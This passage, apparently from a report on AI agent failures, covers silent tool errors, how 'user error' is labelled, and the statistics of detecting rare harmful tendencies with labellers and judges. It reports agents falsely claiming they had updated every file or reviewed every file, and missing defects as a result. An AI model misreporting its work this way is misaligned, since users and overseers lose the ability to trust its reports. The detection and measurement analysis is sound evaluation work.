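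In *SilentProbe*, Ye and Dang (2026) give an example in which the "user" is an agent. They sent four requests to a search service that filters records by seniority and number of employees. A correctly written request returned 28,417 results. Writing "vice_president" instead of "vp" returned none. Writing the employee range as "51-200" instead of "51,200" returned 160,884, the same number as leaving the range out, so the service had apparently ignored it. All four responses reported success without an error message.

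An agent that wrote "vice_president" would tell its user that no one matched. An analyst could easily record this as misuse of the tool and recommend a better model. Ye and Dang say the model has done nothing wrong, which is a bit generous if the agent had access to the list of accepted values. Still, rejecting unknown values with an explanation would prevent the mistake for every agent and human programmer who uses the service.

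People can also make poor decisions because an agent misinformed them. A Reddit user quoted by Mittal and colleagues discovered only later that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, despite reporting that it had. In Smyth and colleagues' experiment, agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. If a company releases faulty software after such a review, someone could have checked the agent's work, but there is little point in having an agent do a review that users must repeat in full.

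A developer can test the label "user error" by counting how many people make the same mistake, changing the design, and counting again. If one user in 500 grants an agent too much access, that user may have been careless, but if a third of users do it and a safer default reduces this to 1%, the old default was a root cause.

### A believable total made up of the wrong cases

Even a sensible set of classes can give misleading results when the class that matters most is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 failures stem from a harmful tendency, and a labeller catches half of them but wrongly flags 2% of the other 980.

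| True cause | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful tendency | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Anything else | about 20 | about 960 | 980 |
| Total | about 30 | about 970 | 1,000 |

The labeller's reported rate of 3% is only one percentage point above the true rate of 2%, but just 10 of the 30 failures it flagged are real cases, and it missed another 10. A team that studied the 30 flagged failures to design a fix would spend most of its time on failures with other causes.

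It is possible to correct the total if the labeller's error rates are known. If $q$ is the share of failures flagged, $s$ the share of real cases caught and $f$ the share of other cases wrongly flagged, then

$$\text{true share} = \frac{q-f}{s-f} = \frac{0.0296-0.02}{0.5-0.02} = 0.02$$

The correction is very sensitive to $f$. If the developer estimates $f$ at 1%, the formula gives 40 real cases instead of 20. At 3%, it gives slightly fewer than zero. To measure a rate of 2% to within one percentage point, people would have to check the labeller on about 750 failures known to have other causes. The correction also adjusts only the total, so it doesn't show which cases are real.

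Real labellers make errors of this size. Advani trained a simple text classifier to find false reports of success, which made up about 7% of the runs. When it flagged 10% of the runs, it found 72% of the false reports, and half of its flags were correct. With the same error rates, it would find about 14 of the 20 cases in the example but also raise about 53 false alarms.

Advani reports that the best language-model judge found only 13% of false reports when it flagged 10% of runs. This comparison makes the judge look worse than it is. The paper's figures imply that nearly half of the test runs were false reports, so even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of runs could have found little more than a fifth of the false reports. The classifier was still clearly better on a fairer measure, which is how often each method ranks a randomly chosen false report as more suspicious than a genuine success.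 The classifier scored about 83% and the judge 64%, while guessing would give 50%.

Reading all the flagged cases will expose the false alarms, but the missed cases are harder to find. Someone who reads 100 of the 970 unflagged failures at random has about a one-in-three chance of seeing none of the ten missed cases.

A second labeller can help estimate how many cases the first one missed. Suppose it also catches 10 of the 20 real cases, including five that the first labeller caught. If the two miss cases independently, the estimated total is 10 × 10 / 5 = 20, which is correct. But two language models with similar training may overlook the same cases. If nine of the cases they catch are the same, the estimate falls to about 11, and their close agreement makes this wrong figure look more reliable. Adding runs in which researchers deliberately produced the harmful behaviour gives a more direct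 measure of how much the labellers miss, but, as with planted errors in attribution tests, it may overstate how well they perform.
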